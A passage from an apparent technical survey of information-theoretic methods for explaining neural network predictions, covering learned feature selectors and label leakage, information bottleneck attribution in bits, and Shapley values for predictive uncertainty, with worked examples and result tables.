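Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) use this measure in *Learning to Explain*. Their method, L2X, trains a second network, the selector, to choose k features for each input x. The selector is trained to maximise the mutual information I(X_S; Y) between the selected features and the output Y of the network being explained. They prove that the ideal selector picks, for each input, the set that minimises the expected number of bits needed to record the output. At (1,1,0) with k = 1, that set is {1}.

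Computing this directly would require the probability of every output given every possible subset, and a text of 400 words has more than 10¹⁹ subsets of ten words. L2X therefore trains a third network, the predictor Q, to estimate the output from any selected subset. Whatever Q is,

E[log P(Y|X_S)] ≥ E[log Q(Y|X_S)].

The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence between P and Q, which is zero when Q equals P. Training the selector and predictor together to raise the right-hand side therefore raises a lower bound on the mutual information, up to a constant.

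A difficulty remains, because choosing a feature is all or nothing and has no gradient. L2X adds random noise Gᵢ to the logarithm of each feature's selection probability pᵢ and turns the results into weights:

Cᵢ = exp[(log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ].

The noise is −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so feature i has the highest noisy value with probability pᵢ. A small τ gives nearly all the weight to one feature while keeping the choice differentiable. With two features whose noisy values differ by 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the higher one gets 99.3% of the weight. L2X draws k sets of weights and keeps each feature's largest weight across the sets. Once trained, the selector explains a new input in one forward pass, whereas LIME needs thousands of model runs.

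Chen and colleagues selected ten words from each film review to explain why a network classified it as positive or negative. With all other words masked, the network classified the review the same way as the full text more than 90% of the time. People who saw only those ten words agreed with the network's classification on 84.4% of 500 reviews.

INVASE, a related method from 2018, lets the number of selected features vary. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) gives its objective as

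KL(P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|x_S)) + λ|S|,

which adds a price per feature to the information lost by hiding the rest. The selector gives each feature its own probability of being kept and learns by trial and error, so that subsets with a low total cost become more likely. However, INVASE trains its predictor on the true labels. Covert and colleagues conclude that the model it explains is this new predictor. It does not, in that form, explain a network that somebody has already trained.

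### Selections that give away the answer

Training a selector and a predictor together allows label leakage, in which the mask itself encodes the class. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each black or white with equal probability, and belongs to class A if they match and class B if they differ. Neither pixel alone carries any information about the class. But a selector that sees both can reveal pixel 1 for class A and pixel 2 for class B, so the predictor can always identify the class from the position of the revealed pixel. A reader would wrongly conclude that one pixel determines the class.

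Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that the loophole is general. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, then with a penalty for each selected feature, the best solution to the joint objective selects at most one. The position of one pixel among 784 can carry 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.3 bits. When they limited L2X to one pixel per digit image, its predictor was right 96.0% of the time.

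Explanations learned with the joint objective can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. In one example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's death. The selector can read the troponin result and reveal only the more useful scan. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which scan it receives, so troponin never appears in the explanation.

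Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks that hide each feature with probability 1/2 whatever the input is. These masks carry no information about the label, so the predictor can't learn a code. The selector then has to choose features whose values are useful to that predictor. To check the methods, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator in the same way and gave it the selected pixels:

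| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison favours REAL-X, whose own predictor was trained on the same kind of mask. Random masks of 784 pixels also nearly always leave between 350 and 434 visible, so the evaluator was almost never trained on images with only one pixel visible, and 11.4% may understate what one pixel reveals. Neither point explains a drop of 85 percentage points. Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of four, against 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. Its selections are therefore medically sensible, but that is not evidence that a network relied on them.

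### Selection without leakage

REAL-X reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) define two kinds of leakage. A selector has label leakage if, given the selected values, knowing that it selected them changes the probability of a label. It has feature leakage if that knowledge changes the probabilities of the hidden features' values. They prove that a selector has neither if and only if its probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values in that set.

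To test existing methods, they built a problem with ten binary features and calculated the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X exceeded this limit, so all three leak.

Even exact relevant sets can leak the output through the choice of features. Suppose a selector for the three-input example always returns the single feature that best preserves the decision. The selector returns x1 = 1 whenever the output is 1, x2 = 0 or x3 = 0 at (1,0,0), where the output is 0, and x1 = 0 whenever x1 is 0. Someone who knows this rule can always read the output from the one returned feature, even though x1 = 1 by itself gives an output of 1 with probability only 0.75.

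The explanation at (1,1,0) is still correct, since fixing x1 preserves the decision in 75% of fill-ins, and the user of a post-hoc explanation already knows the decision. Leakage is harmful when people treat a predictor's accuracy as proof that the selected features are enough, or when they form their own judgement from those features.

Oosterhuis and colleagues propose SUWR, a method without leakage that reveals features one step at a time. Each choice depends only on the values revealed so far, and the method can't take a feature back. For the three-input example, it could reveal x1 and stop if it is 0, otherwise reveal x2 and stop if that is 1, and otherwise reveal x3. This uses 1.75 features on average, compared with 1.5 for the smallest sets that guarantee the decision. At (1,0,1) it reveals all three features, although x1 and x3 would be enough. Nothing has been revealed before the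 first choice, so every input starts with the same feature or a random draw from the same distribution.

In the paper's experiments, SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X when both used the same number of pixels or patches, on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. It classified one pair of trousers from two small patches, and the guarantee means that its predictor used nothing else. The guarantee doesn't extend to existing networks, because SUWR, like INVASE, builds a new self-explaining model.

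Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled* that ordinary scores can leak too. Methods such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM explain one class at a time, and can make that class look more likely than it is if users see only the top-scored features. In their example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain", and hiding the word "denies" could raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%. Their alternative, SHAP-KL, favours features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to those given the full input.

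### Sufficient sets with guarantees

Other researchers require the decision to stay the same under every fill-in (δ = 1). They use verifiers, programs that can prove no input in a given region changes a network's decision. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), the region contains every input within a chosen radius of the actual one. The search starts with all features fixed and frees one at a time whenever the verifier can prove that the decision still holds. A small radius makes the guarantee easy to satisfy. If the decision is stable throughout the region, the empty set is sufficient, even though some features may matter a great deal outside it.

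The search ends with a set from which no feature can be dropped, but a different set may be smaller. Finding the smallest set is intractable for general networks, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, because the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, which puts it at least a level above NP. The problem is much easier for neural additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) contrasts the two kinds of minimal set on such a model. Suppose the output is 1, the decision flips below 0, and freeing the four features can lower the output by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A search that frees the last feature first cannot free any others, so it keeps three. A search that frees the two weakest features first keeps only two, the fewest possible. Freeing features in order from weakest to strongest effect finds this smallest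 set because the effects add up.

Allowing exceptions makes the search harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) attributes this to the way keeping more features can make a decision less stable, as adding x3 to {1} did. Consider a network that outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal, where each input is 1 with probability 0.3. At (1,1), keeping both inputs always preserves the output, keeping either one preserves it 30% of the time, and keeping neither preserves it 58% of the time. If δ is 0.5, a search that drops one feature at a time keeps both inputs, even though keeping neither would be enough.

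Bassan and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the probability is averaged over all inputs. In the three-input example, adding x3 to the set {x1} raises the average from 0.813 to 0.875. Dropping features one at a time therefore always ends with a sufficient set that contains no smaller one. On a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. But such a set describes the network's behaviour in general. For a single decision, finding a set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees. For neural networks, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest size unless P = NP.

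A set that preserves a decision with a probability below 1 is nearly the same as an anchor. Günther and colleagues proved that anchors with exceptions are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and this probably holds for such a set too. A set without exceptions avoids that problem because it fixes the output for a whole region of inputs. Sets without exceptions can be very large, however, and Bassan and colleagues report that this is a common reason for accepting exceptions.

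## The case for information, second form: counting the bits that pass through the network

The soft masks of rate-distortion explanation give each feature a number between 0 and 1, with no unit. Information bottleneck attribution also mixes signal with noise, but its scores are in bits. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) add as much noise as they can to a middle layer of a trained image network without spoiling its classification, then score each region by the information that still gets through. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces score up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scores almost zero. They claim as advantages over other methods that the scores have an absolute unit and that regions scoring zero are provably unnecessary for the network's classification.

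The underlying idea dates from 2000, when Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck. The method maximises I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z) to find a summary Z of an input X that keeps as much information as possible about a target Y while retaining little about X. A larger β gives a more compressed summary.

### A bottleneck inside a trained network

The procedure doesn't change the network's weights:

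1. Choose a layer whose activations still record where things are in the picture. In ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, Schulz and colleagues use the end of the third block.
2. Run the network on many images to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation.
3. Replace part of each activation R with noise, Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is Gaussian with the same μ and σ. The activation passes unchanged if λ = 1 and disappears if λ = 0.
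4. Measure the information passed with a KL divergence.
5. Adjust the values of λ to minimise the cross-entropy plus β times the information passed. The cross-entropy is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the class being explained.
6. Add up the information at each position and stretch the resulting grid over the photograph.

Step 4 needs an approximation. The mutual information I(R;Z) is the average divergence between the distribution of Z for one image and its distribution over all images, P(Z). Nobody can calculate P(Z) for a real network, so Schulz and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian Q that has mean μ and standard deviation σ and treats all activations as independent. This gives

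average of D(P(Z|R)‖Q) = I(R;Z) + D(P(Z)‖Q).

The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the mutual information. The bound holds for the average over images, but a heat map shows the divergence for a single image, which can be too low as well as too high.

To explain one image, the method takes ten steps with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, and each step uses ten copies with different noise, for a total of 100 runs of the network. Every λ starts at 0.993, so almost everything passes at first. The method also blurs λ across neighbouring positions, because some later layers skip positions and would otherwise leave a grid pattern in the map.

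A second version, the readout bottleneck, trains a small extra network to predict λ from the activations at several depths. After training, attributing a new image takes only one forward pass and a run of the readout network. Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-image version, which did better in their tests.

### The cost of one activation

Let r = (R − μ)/σ be the activation in standard deviations from its mean. On this scale, Z has mean λr and standard deviation 1 − λ, and Q has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The divergence between a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s and the standard Gaussian is ½(s² + m² − 1 − 2 ln s), so the information passed is

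½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1 − 2 ln(1 − λ)] nats.

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms and equals 1.443 bits. For r = 2 and λ = 0.5, the formula gives ½(0.25 + 1 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits.

| λ | Bits at r = 0 | Bits at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 0.99 | 5.92 | 8.75 |
| 0.999 | 9.24 | 12.12 |

Unusual activations use more bits, but even an activation exactly at its mean uses some, because a precise reading of it still rules out other values. As λ approaches 1, each tenfold reduction in the noise adds about 3.3 bits, so the number of bits grows without limit.

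The decision does not appear in the formula. It affects the scores only through the cross-entropy, which keeps λ high where noise would make the prediction worse.

### The original results

Schulz and colleagues compared the method with ten others on two image networks, ResNet-50 and the older VGG-16. They used three tests: whether scores predict the effect of masking random pixels, whether high scores fall on the labelled object, and how the output changes as tiles are removed in order of their scores. The bottleneck came first in five of six settings. Its largest lead was on the labelled-object test. For ResNet-50, 62.0% of the top-scored pixels lay inside the object's bounding box, compared with 46.8% for the best earlier method. A variant of Grad-CAM beat it only in tile removal on ResNet-50, by 0.577 to 0.573.

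The bottleneck's settings came from a search for the best result on tile removal, while the other methods kept their authors' recommended settings. The tile comparison is therefore somewhat biased towards the bottleneck. The search can't easily explain the bottleneck's lead on bounding boxes, but that test is imperfect because a network may also use evidence outside the box.

### What a score of zero guarantees

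If a network still gives the same answer after noise has replaced part of a layer, it did not need that part. But Schulz and colleagues note that the information "might still be used when no noise is added".

The three-input example shows the difference at (1,1,1), where x1 and either x2 or x3 are sufficient to determine the output. A bottleneck on the inputs can therefore give one of x2 and x3 a score of zero, although the network uses both.

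The bottleneck method can miss relevant regions in medical images, which often contain several signs of the same disease. *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a chest X-ray with several regions at the highest severity. The original method marked only two of them, since those were enough for the prediction. The paper's alternative, Inverse IBA, looks for the smallest part of the image whose removal destroys the prediction, and it marked them all. Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021) report that the bottleneck's maps also tend to underestimate the region behind a diagnosis in CT scans of COVID-19 patients, although four physicians mostly preferred these maps to Grad-CAM's.

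The guarantee is also for positions in a layer rather than for pixels. Each position in the middle of a convolutional network draws on a patch of the photograph much wider than its cell in the heat map, so information from the pixels under a zero in the map can still pass through at neighbouring positions.

The noise can also change the network's decision. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the test images correctly, but with per-image bottlenecks at the recommended β it classified 98.4% correctly. The fitting procedure uses the right label and can suppress evidence against it. The readout network chooses λ without the label, and accuracy with its masks was only 66.0%. When the original network was wrong, a map fitted to the right label shows what could have supported that label but can't explain the network's answer.

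### Moving the bottleneck to the input

A bottleneck in a middle layer gives coarse maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show that moving the bottleneck nearer the input for finer maps fails because the Gaussian Q describes early layers poorly. The bound then overestimates the information, so the method adds too much noise. As they moved it towards the input of VGG-16, the broom that determined the classification faded from the map.

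The InputIBA method first fits an ordinary bottleneck at a deep layer. It then trains a generative model to find an input mask, λ_G, that produces the same distribution at that layer. This mask supplies a better reference distribution for a final bottleneck on the pixels. A pixel's bit count is the same as in the original method if λ_G is 0, and zero if λ_G is 1. At r = 2 and a final λ of 0.9, raising λ_G from 0 to 0.9 reduces the count from 4.94 bits to 1.05.

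InputIBA reached 0.476 on a measure of how tightly the scores fit the labelled object, compared with 0.356 for the original method and 0.155 for Integrated Gradients. One map took 24 seconds. InputIBA also works on recurrent text networks, where the original method gave high scores to every word of a film review.

### Bottlenecks in language and image-text models

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, put the bottleneck after the ninth of twelve layers in BERT, an early language transformer. They removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores and measured the fall in the probability of the target class:

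| Task | Bottleneck | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| Inference between sentences (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

The bottleneck won clearly on the first two tasks but lost narrowly on news articles, where no method found tokens that mattered much. The result also depended on the layer, with layers 1, 8 and 9 giving the most useful scores on film reviews. More recently, *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) applied bottleneck masks to attention weights to trace how information flows through models that rank search results.

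*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that match images with text, raises several objections to the standard method. Its random noise makes maps vary between runs, its results depend heavily on β, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so evidence against a match never gets a negative score. In one of the paper's examples, an earlier bottleneck method highlighted a cat's face when the text was about a dog. The paper removes the randomness by using a single λ for the whole layer and letting the noise shrink to zero. But its bound on the information, in bits, is proportional to λ²/σ², where σ is now the size of the noise, so the bound becomes infinite in that limit. It can still rank values of λ at each noise level.

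If a caption doesn't describe the picture, the standard objective still rewards any statistical link between them and produces what Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call "forced explanations". Their version of the objective estimates how reliable each image-caption pair is and fits unreliable pairs less strongly, so a completely mismatched pair gets a nearly blank map.

### One mask across many layers

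Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, found that the choice of layer can change the explanation completely. For one photograph of a cannon, a bottleneck at an early layer highlighted the barrel, while bottlenecks at two later layers highlighted different parts of the wheels. No layer was consistently best.

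CoIBA inserts bottlenecks into a range of layers and gives each image patch a single λ that applies in all of them. Two tests on a standard vision transformer used the resulting scores, one deleting pixels in order of score and the other inserting them in the same order. A good map should give a low result for deletion and a high one for insertion. CoIBA scored 13.0 on deletion and 62.6 on insertion, compared with 17.2 and 59.1 for the original method. On synthetic pictures of birds with known parts, it scored 0.90 overall, compared with 0.81 for the original and 0.88 for the best other methods.

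CoIBA limits only the information that passes the first bottleneck. Hong and colleagues justify this by claiming that this amount is at least as large as the average over all the bottlenecks, which isn't true in general. Suppose the first bottleneck passes a coin toss with λ = 0.9, and the second passes on the first's output with the same λ. The first transmits at most 1 bit, because a coin toss contains no more. The second transmits about 1.4 bits about the signal it receives, because that signal includes the first bottleneck's noise. The bound depends on this claim, though the test results don't.

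All of these methods explain a network that has already been trained. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) instead trains a vision transformer with bottlenecks that limit the information its patches exchange. The measurements therefore describe a model trained under that limit, and can't explain one trained without it.

### In what sense is the scale absolute?

Schulz and colleagues say that bits provide an "absolute frame of reference" for comparing regions, images and models. This is partly right, because zero bits means that no information passes, and the unit doesn't depend on the size of the activations. If a developer doubles every activation in a layer and halves the weights applied to them, the network computes the same function and the number of bits stays the same, but the gradient with respect to those activations halves.

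But the number of bits also depends on β. Schulz and colleagues report these averages for ResNet-50, where k is the number of activations in the layer:

| β | Information per activation | Accuracy with the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% |

The information falls by a factor of five between the first row and the third, while accuracy hardly changes. Saying that a region provides 2 bits therefore means little without the value of β. The bits also can't be expressed as a share of what the network normally uses, because the formula gives infinity when there is no noise.

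Even the unit in the published figures is uncertain. At the starting value of λ, the formula gives an average of 5.0 nats per activation, but the paper reports 2.5, which is what the formula gives if the variance of the noise is 1 − λ instead of (1 − λ)².

The Gaussian assumption adds a larger distortion. In the three-input example, each input is a coin toss, with r equal to 1 or −1, so it can carry at most 1 bit. At λ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.64 bits, while the true mutual information is about 0.49. At λ = 0.9 it gives 3.19 bits, over three times the possible maximum. The total also counts copied activations twice, because Q treats them as independent. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different totals at the same λ, which makes comparisons between models doubtful.

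The bits measure how much detail about the activations reaches the later layers, and this is usually far more than the decision requires. The chosen layer of ResNet-50 has about 400,000 activations, so an average of 0.098 bits each adds up to tens of thousands of bits per photograph, while ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 classes. Comparing two regions of one photograph under fixed settings avoids many of these problems, and the ranking of regions can be useful even if the totals aren't.

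Reveal-IG, the path method from Murphy and Shrestha, makes more limited use of information. For tabular data, it can use entropy to set the pace along the path, so that all features lose the same fraction of their uncertainty at each step, but its scores are in units of the output, not bits.

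## The case for explaining what makes the network uncertain

Most of the scores described so far explain why a network gave a particular answer, and they can miss a feature that affects only how reliable the answer is. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. An outcome Y follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z, where X and Z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best single prediction of Y is X, so ordinary Shapley values give X all the credit and Z none. Yet Z determines how far off the prediction is likely to be. To cover about 95% of outcomes, the margin on either side of the prediction has to be about 0.2 when Z is 0.1 and about 1.8 when Z is 0.9.

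Knowing the source of the uncertainty can show a user what to find out next. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that wrongly predicts lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks but is otherwise healthy. The prediction's uncertainty is 0.916, of which 0.48 comes from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this concluded that the form should ask how much the man smokes. The scores come from a decoder that tries to rebuild the patient's record from the network's internal summary. Each entry's score is the decoder's error on that entry, weighted by the entry's importance to the prediction. The oncologist's reading is plausible, but the score shows only that the decoder rebuilt an important entry badly, not why. In a user study, medical experts who saw such explanations became more confident in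 correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones than with the uncertainty score alone.

Most other researchers start from an existing measure of uncertainty and divide it among the features.

### Shapley values in bits

Watson and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. Let P(Y|x_S) be the distribution of the outcome given only the features in S, and P(Y|x) the distribution given the complete input. They compare four value functions. The last column shows each one applied to the three-input example at (1,1,0).

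| Game | Value of a set S | Sum of the scores | Scores of x1, x2, x3 in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | −D(P(Y\|x) ‖ P(Y\|x_S)) | D(P(Y\|x) ‖ P(Y)) | 1.00, 0.71, −0.29 |
| Cross-entropy | −(bits needed to record outcomes of P(Y\|x) with a code made for P(Y\|x_S)) | the same | the same |
| Information gain | −H(Y\|x_S) | H(Y) − H(Y\|x) | 0.516, 0.422, 0.016 |
| Entropy | H(Y\|x_S) | H(Y\|x) − H(Y) | −0.516, −0.422, −0.016 |

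SHAP-KL uses the KL game. Cross-entropy is KL divergence plus the entropy of P(Y|x). That entropy doesn't depend on S, so the KL and cross-entropy games give identical scores. The scores from the information gain and entropy games differ only in sign.

In the example, the output at the complete input is certainly 1, so the KL value of a set is the logarithm of the probability of an output of 1 given that set. Learning that x1 = 1 doubles this probability whatever else one knows, so x1 gets exactly 1 bit. The three KL scores add up to 1.415 bits. The information-gain scores add up to 0.954 bits, which is the entropy of the output before any input is known.

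The score of x3 is negative in the KL game and slightly positive in the information-gain game. The reason lies in what x3 adds at each stage:

| Already known | Probability of 1 before and after learning x3 = 0 | KL contribution | Information gain | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.375 → 0.25 | −0.585 | 0.143 | 2 of 6 |
| x1 | 0.75 → 0.5 | −0.585 | −0.189 | 1 of 6 |
| x2 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
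| x1 and x2 | 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 6 |

Learning only that x3 = 0 makes a person more confident that the output is 0. That answer is wrong, so the change counts as a loss in the KL game. It counts as a gain in the information-gain game, where greater confidence in either output scores positively. The KL scores are better for a user who wants to know what supports the decision, since information gain can give misleading evidence a positive score.

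Information gain can be negative, as it is for x3 once x1 is known. The sum of all the scores is also negative if Y is more uncertain given the complete input than before any feature was known. In a single-feature example from Watson and colleagues, X is 1 with probability 0.8, and Y is 1 with probability 0.75 if X = 1 and 0.5 if X = 0. Learning that X = 0 raises the entropy of Y from 0.881 bits to 1 bit, so the total gain is −0.119 bits. Watson and colleagues write each contribution as a mutual information, although ordinary mutual information is never negative.

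### What a contribution of zero means

The information-theoretic games are more closely linked to statistical independence than ordinary SHAP is. Y is conditionally independent of a feature given S if learning the feature never changes the distribution of Y once the features in S are known. Watson and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the feature contributes zero to S at every possible input. In ordinary SHAP, independence also implies a zero contribution, but a zero contribution doesn't imply independence, as Z in the opening example shows.

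At a single input, independence may hold only for the particular values of the features in S. In the three-input example, the output generally depends on x3, but not once x2 is known to be 1, so x3 then contributes zero.

A zero at one input doesn't prove independence, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose X and Z are fair coin tosses and Y is 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.2Z. Learning that X = 1 raises the probability of Y = 1 from 0.4 to 0.6. At X = 1 and Z = 1 the true probability is 0.5, equally far from both, so X's KL contribution is zero. Watson and colleagues prove that exact cancellation requires a very special choice of probabilities, but they warn that near-cancellation may be common in finite samples.

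These results also concern contributions to a single set, while a Shapley value averages contributions over many sets. The information gain of x3 is 0.143 bits in two orders and −0.189 bits in another, but it averages only 0.016 bits. A Shapley value near zero is therefore much weaker evidence of independence than a contribution of zero to every set.

### Averaging the entropy changes the game

Calculating P(Y|x_S) for every subset is usually infeasible. In their experiments, Watson and colleagues instead fill in the missing features at random, calculate the entropy of the model's prediction for each completed input and take the average:

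v(S) = E[H(Y|X) | x_S].

This is ordinary SHAP with an uncertainty estimate in place of the prediction. Earlier researchers had used other methods to relate uncertainty to input features. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) measures how aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty respond to small changes in each feature, and *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) adapts standard image methods to explain the entropy of the predicted classes.

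The averaged game measures something different from the original one. Its scores add up to the entropy at this input minus the average entropy over all inputs, so they explain why the network is more or less uncertain about this input than about a typical one. Watson and colleagues show that the two value functions differ by a KL divergence, which measures how much the hidden features would still reveal about Y on average.

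In the three-input example, the network gives a definite answer for each of its eight possible inputs, so the averaged entropy is zero for every subset and all three features score zero. The theorem on independence fails for this game, since x1 scores zero even though it clearly carries information about the output.

In the opening example, the averaged game gives Z a score of log₂ Z + 1.443 bits, which is 0.44 at Z = 0.5 and −1.88 at Z = 0.1. It gives X a score of zero, because X shifts the distribution without widening it. Ordinary SHAP explains the prediction but not its spread, so a user who wants to understand both needs both sets of scores. The original entropy game credits X as well as Z, because knowing X narrows the range of likely outcomes.

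### Finding shifted and noisy features

Watson and colleagues tested the averaged game on a benchmark with ten inputs, in which the mean of the outcome depends only on X6 to X10 and its variance only on X1 to X5. They trained one model to predict the mean from 2,000 examples and another to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared errors. Both were boosted decision trees, not neural networks. On 1,000 test cases, the variance scores clustered around zero for X6 to X10, as did the mean scores for X1 to X5. When they deleted half of the table's entries, an input that affects the variance still had a 68.2% chance of ranking above one that doesn't, compared with 50% for random guessing.

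They also propose a way to check whether a feature's scores concentrate around zero. They fit the model on half of the data, calculate the feature's score for every example in the other half, and cut off the extremes to get an interval. With 1,000 scores and a target of 90%, the interval runs from roughly the 50th smallest to the 950th smallest. The score of a new example from the same population then falls inside it with about 90% probability, whatever the distribution of scores. On the benchmark, actual coverage was between 89.5% and 90.4%.

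Every feature's interval contained zero, including those of the features that control the variance, because a feature can raise uncertainty in some cases and lower it in others. The useful information is therefore the interval's width. The interval for X4, which affects the variance, ran from −0.477 to 1.025, and the one for X9, which doesn't, ran from −0.052 to 0.129. The user has to decide how narrow an interval must be to suggest that a feature is uninformative. Watson and colleagues add that a narrow interval is necessary but not sufficient evidence of this, and that the test suits tables and text better than images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning.

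Watson and colleagues also tested the method under covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs after training. They added a little noise to one randomly chosen feature in the test data of four small classification datasets. The altered feature received large positive or negative scores, even though its values rarely left the range seen in training. They show this in plots but don't report how often the method would identify the altered feature.

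For neural networks, the evidence is mostly visual. On pairs of similar handwritten digits, the upper loop of a nine reduced epistemic uncertainty and the odd angle of an eight increased it. In a film review, the model's uncertainty came partly from the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". These results are plausible, but nobody knows the correct scores to compare them with.

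### Explaining a predicted variance or interval

A network that predicts a number can also be trained to predict its own variance, and any standard attribution method can then explain that second output. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, add one output neuron to an existing network and fine-tune it to minimise

ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²,

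where μ is the predicted mean and σ² the predicted variance. For a given error, the best variance is the squared error, so the network learns to predict a large variance where its errors tend to be large. Fine-tuning changes the network, so the scores explain the modified version.

Iversen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 75 features, of which five controlled the noise. They measured what share of these five appeared among the five highest-scored features for each case:

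| Method | Simple noise | Complex noise |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on the predicted variance | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| The method of Watson and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| CLUE, a counterfactual method | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A random ranking would also score 0.07. The methods in the top two rows both apply SHAP to an estimate of the spread, but Iversen and colleagues used a neural network for their own method and boosted trees for the other. The gap between their scores may therefore mostly reflect how well each model learned the noise. On two of three real datasets with added complex noise, the two methods tied.

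The choice of attribution method also matters. In another test, each image contained a white digit that set the mean of the target and a grey digit that set its standard deviation. Relevance propagation assigned most of the variance score to the grey digit, while Integrated Gradients split it about equally between the two.

Conformal prediction measures uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. It records a model's errors on held-out examples and chooses a margin that would have covered, say, 90% of them. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) uses the width of the resulting interval as the value function. The method can also explain the interval's upper end alone, which is what matters to someone preparing for a flood. In the simplest version, the margin is the same for every input, and so are the scores for the width. Adaptive versions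 let the margin vary with the predicted spread.

Il Idrissi and colleagues find the value of a set S by retraining the model on only the features in S. On a benchmark similar to the one above, the scores for interval width lay between those for the mean and those for the variance. This makes sense because a model trained without a feature that affects the mean makes larger errors and needs a wider interval. Retraining therefore gives X credit in the opening example, as the original entropy game does, but the scores describe a family of models instead of one trained network. It also takes a lot of computation. With 16 features there are 65,536 models to train, though sampling 1,000 orders of the features cut the running time to about a tenth.

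### Where the members of an ensemble disagree

The variance of an ensemble's predictions can be large for reasons that no single member reveals. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain it by attributing each member's prediction separately and comparing the scores. If eₘ is the list of feature scores for member m, the explanation is the covariance of these lists:

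R = Covₘ(eₘ).

R is a table with one entry for each pair of features. If each member's scores add up to its prediction, all the entries of R add up to the variance of the predictions.

Suppose one member gives two features the scores (3,1) and another gives them (1,1). Their predictions are 4 and 2, so the variance is 1, and R assigns all of it to the first feature. If the scores are instead (3,1) and (1,3), both members predict 4 and there is no variance. R then contains 1 for each feature alone and −1 for each of the two entries that pair them, so its entries sum to zero.

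A heat map needs one number per feature. Bley and colleagues consider keeping only the diagonal, meaning each feature's own variance, and adding in its share of the interactions. In the second case the diagonal gives both features a score of 1 even though the ensemble agrees completely, while the other summary correctly gives zero. Yet the diagonal did better in their experiments. On seven regression datasets they removed features in order of their scores and measured how fast the variance fell, with lower numbers being better:

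| Method | Ten separate networks | One network with random dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP scores, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
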